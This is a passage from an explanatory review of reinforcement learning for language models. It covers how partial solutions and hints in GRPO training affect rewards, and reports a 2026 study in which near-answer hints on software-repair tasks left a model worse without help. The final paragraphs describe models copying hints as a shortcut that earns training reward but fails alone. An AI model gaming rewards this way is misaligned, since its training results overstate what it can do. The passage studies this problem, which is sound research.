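In theory, partial solutions should reduce the share of rewards that go to lucky guesses. On a four-option question, a partial solution that raises the model's chance of reasoning to the answer from 1% to 50% would raise the share of rewarded attempts that reached the answer by reasoning from 4% to 80%. But a partial solution may also contain a result that makes the answer easy to guess, which would offset some of the benefit. Neither Beliaev nor Qu and colleagues tested for shortcuts; both measured only accuracy.

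One experiment by Qu and colleagues suggests that the model can become dependent on help. They told it to continue from the partial solution without repeating or referring to any of it. This raised the model's success rate on problems with help but lowered it on the same problems without help. Qu and colleagues think that going back over the given steps teaches the model to reach similar points by itself. Whatever the explanation, the model's success rate during training was higher than it could achieve alone.

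### Hints that left a worse model

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure of this approach. The researchers used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software faults, and compared several kinds of written help. One kind was close to the answer and described concrete code changes, including the names of variables or functions. Another explained when and why a type of repair works, but left the model to find the relevant code and write the change. The researchers tested the trained models without any help on three sets of repair tasks, running each set three times.

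| Training | Average success without help (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1 |
| GRPO without help | 35.3 |
| GRPO with near-answer hints | 32.7 |
| GRPO with explanations of the repair | 38.3 |

Near-answer hints greatly increased success during training, but the resulting model did worse without hints than a model trained with no help. Part of that gap may come from the amount of training, because the model trained without help made twice as many attempts. The comparison between the two kinds of help doesn't have this problem, and near-answer hints led to a score 5.6 points lower than the other kind.

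Near-answer hints let the model skip work that it later had to do alone, such as finding the faulty code. They shortened its attempts by 40.8% compared with attempts made without help, whereas explanations shortened them by 14.5%. Near-answer hints also produced more groups in which every attempt succeeded, which give GRPO no learning signal. Only 39.0% of groups contained both successes and failures, compared with 46.5% for explanations.

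Gradually withdrawing the near-answer hints during training might have reduced the damage, but Tang and colleagues don't report testing this. They recommend against withdrawing software tools that the model learned to use in training. Removing these tools from their best agent lowered its success rate by up to 7.7 points, so they count the tools as part of the finished system.

Copying a hint that nearly gives the answer fits the definition of a shortcut, because it earns rewards in training and fails without the hint. The success rates and attempt lengths that Tang and colleagues measured are consistent with copying but don't show how often it happened. A more direct test would be to give the model hints that point to the wrong piece of code and count how often it follows them.
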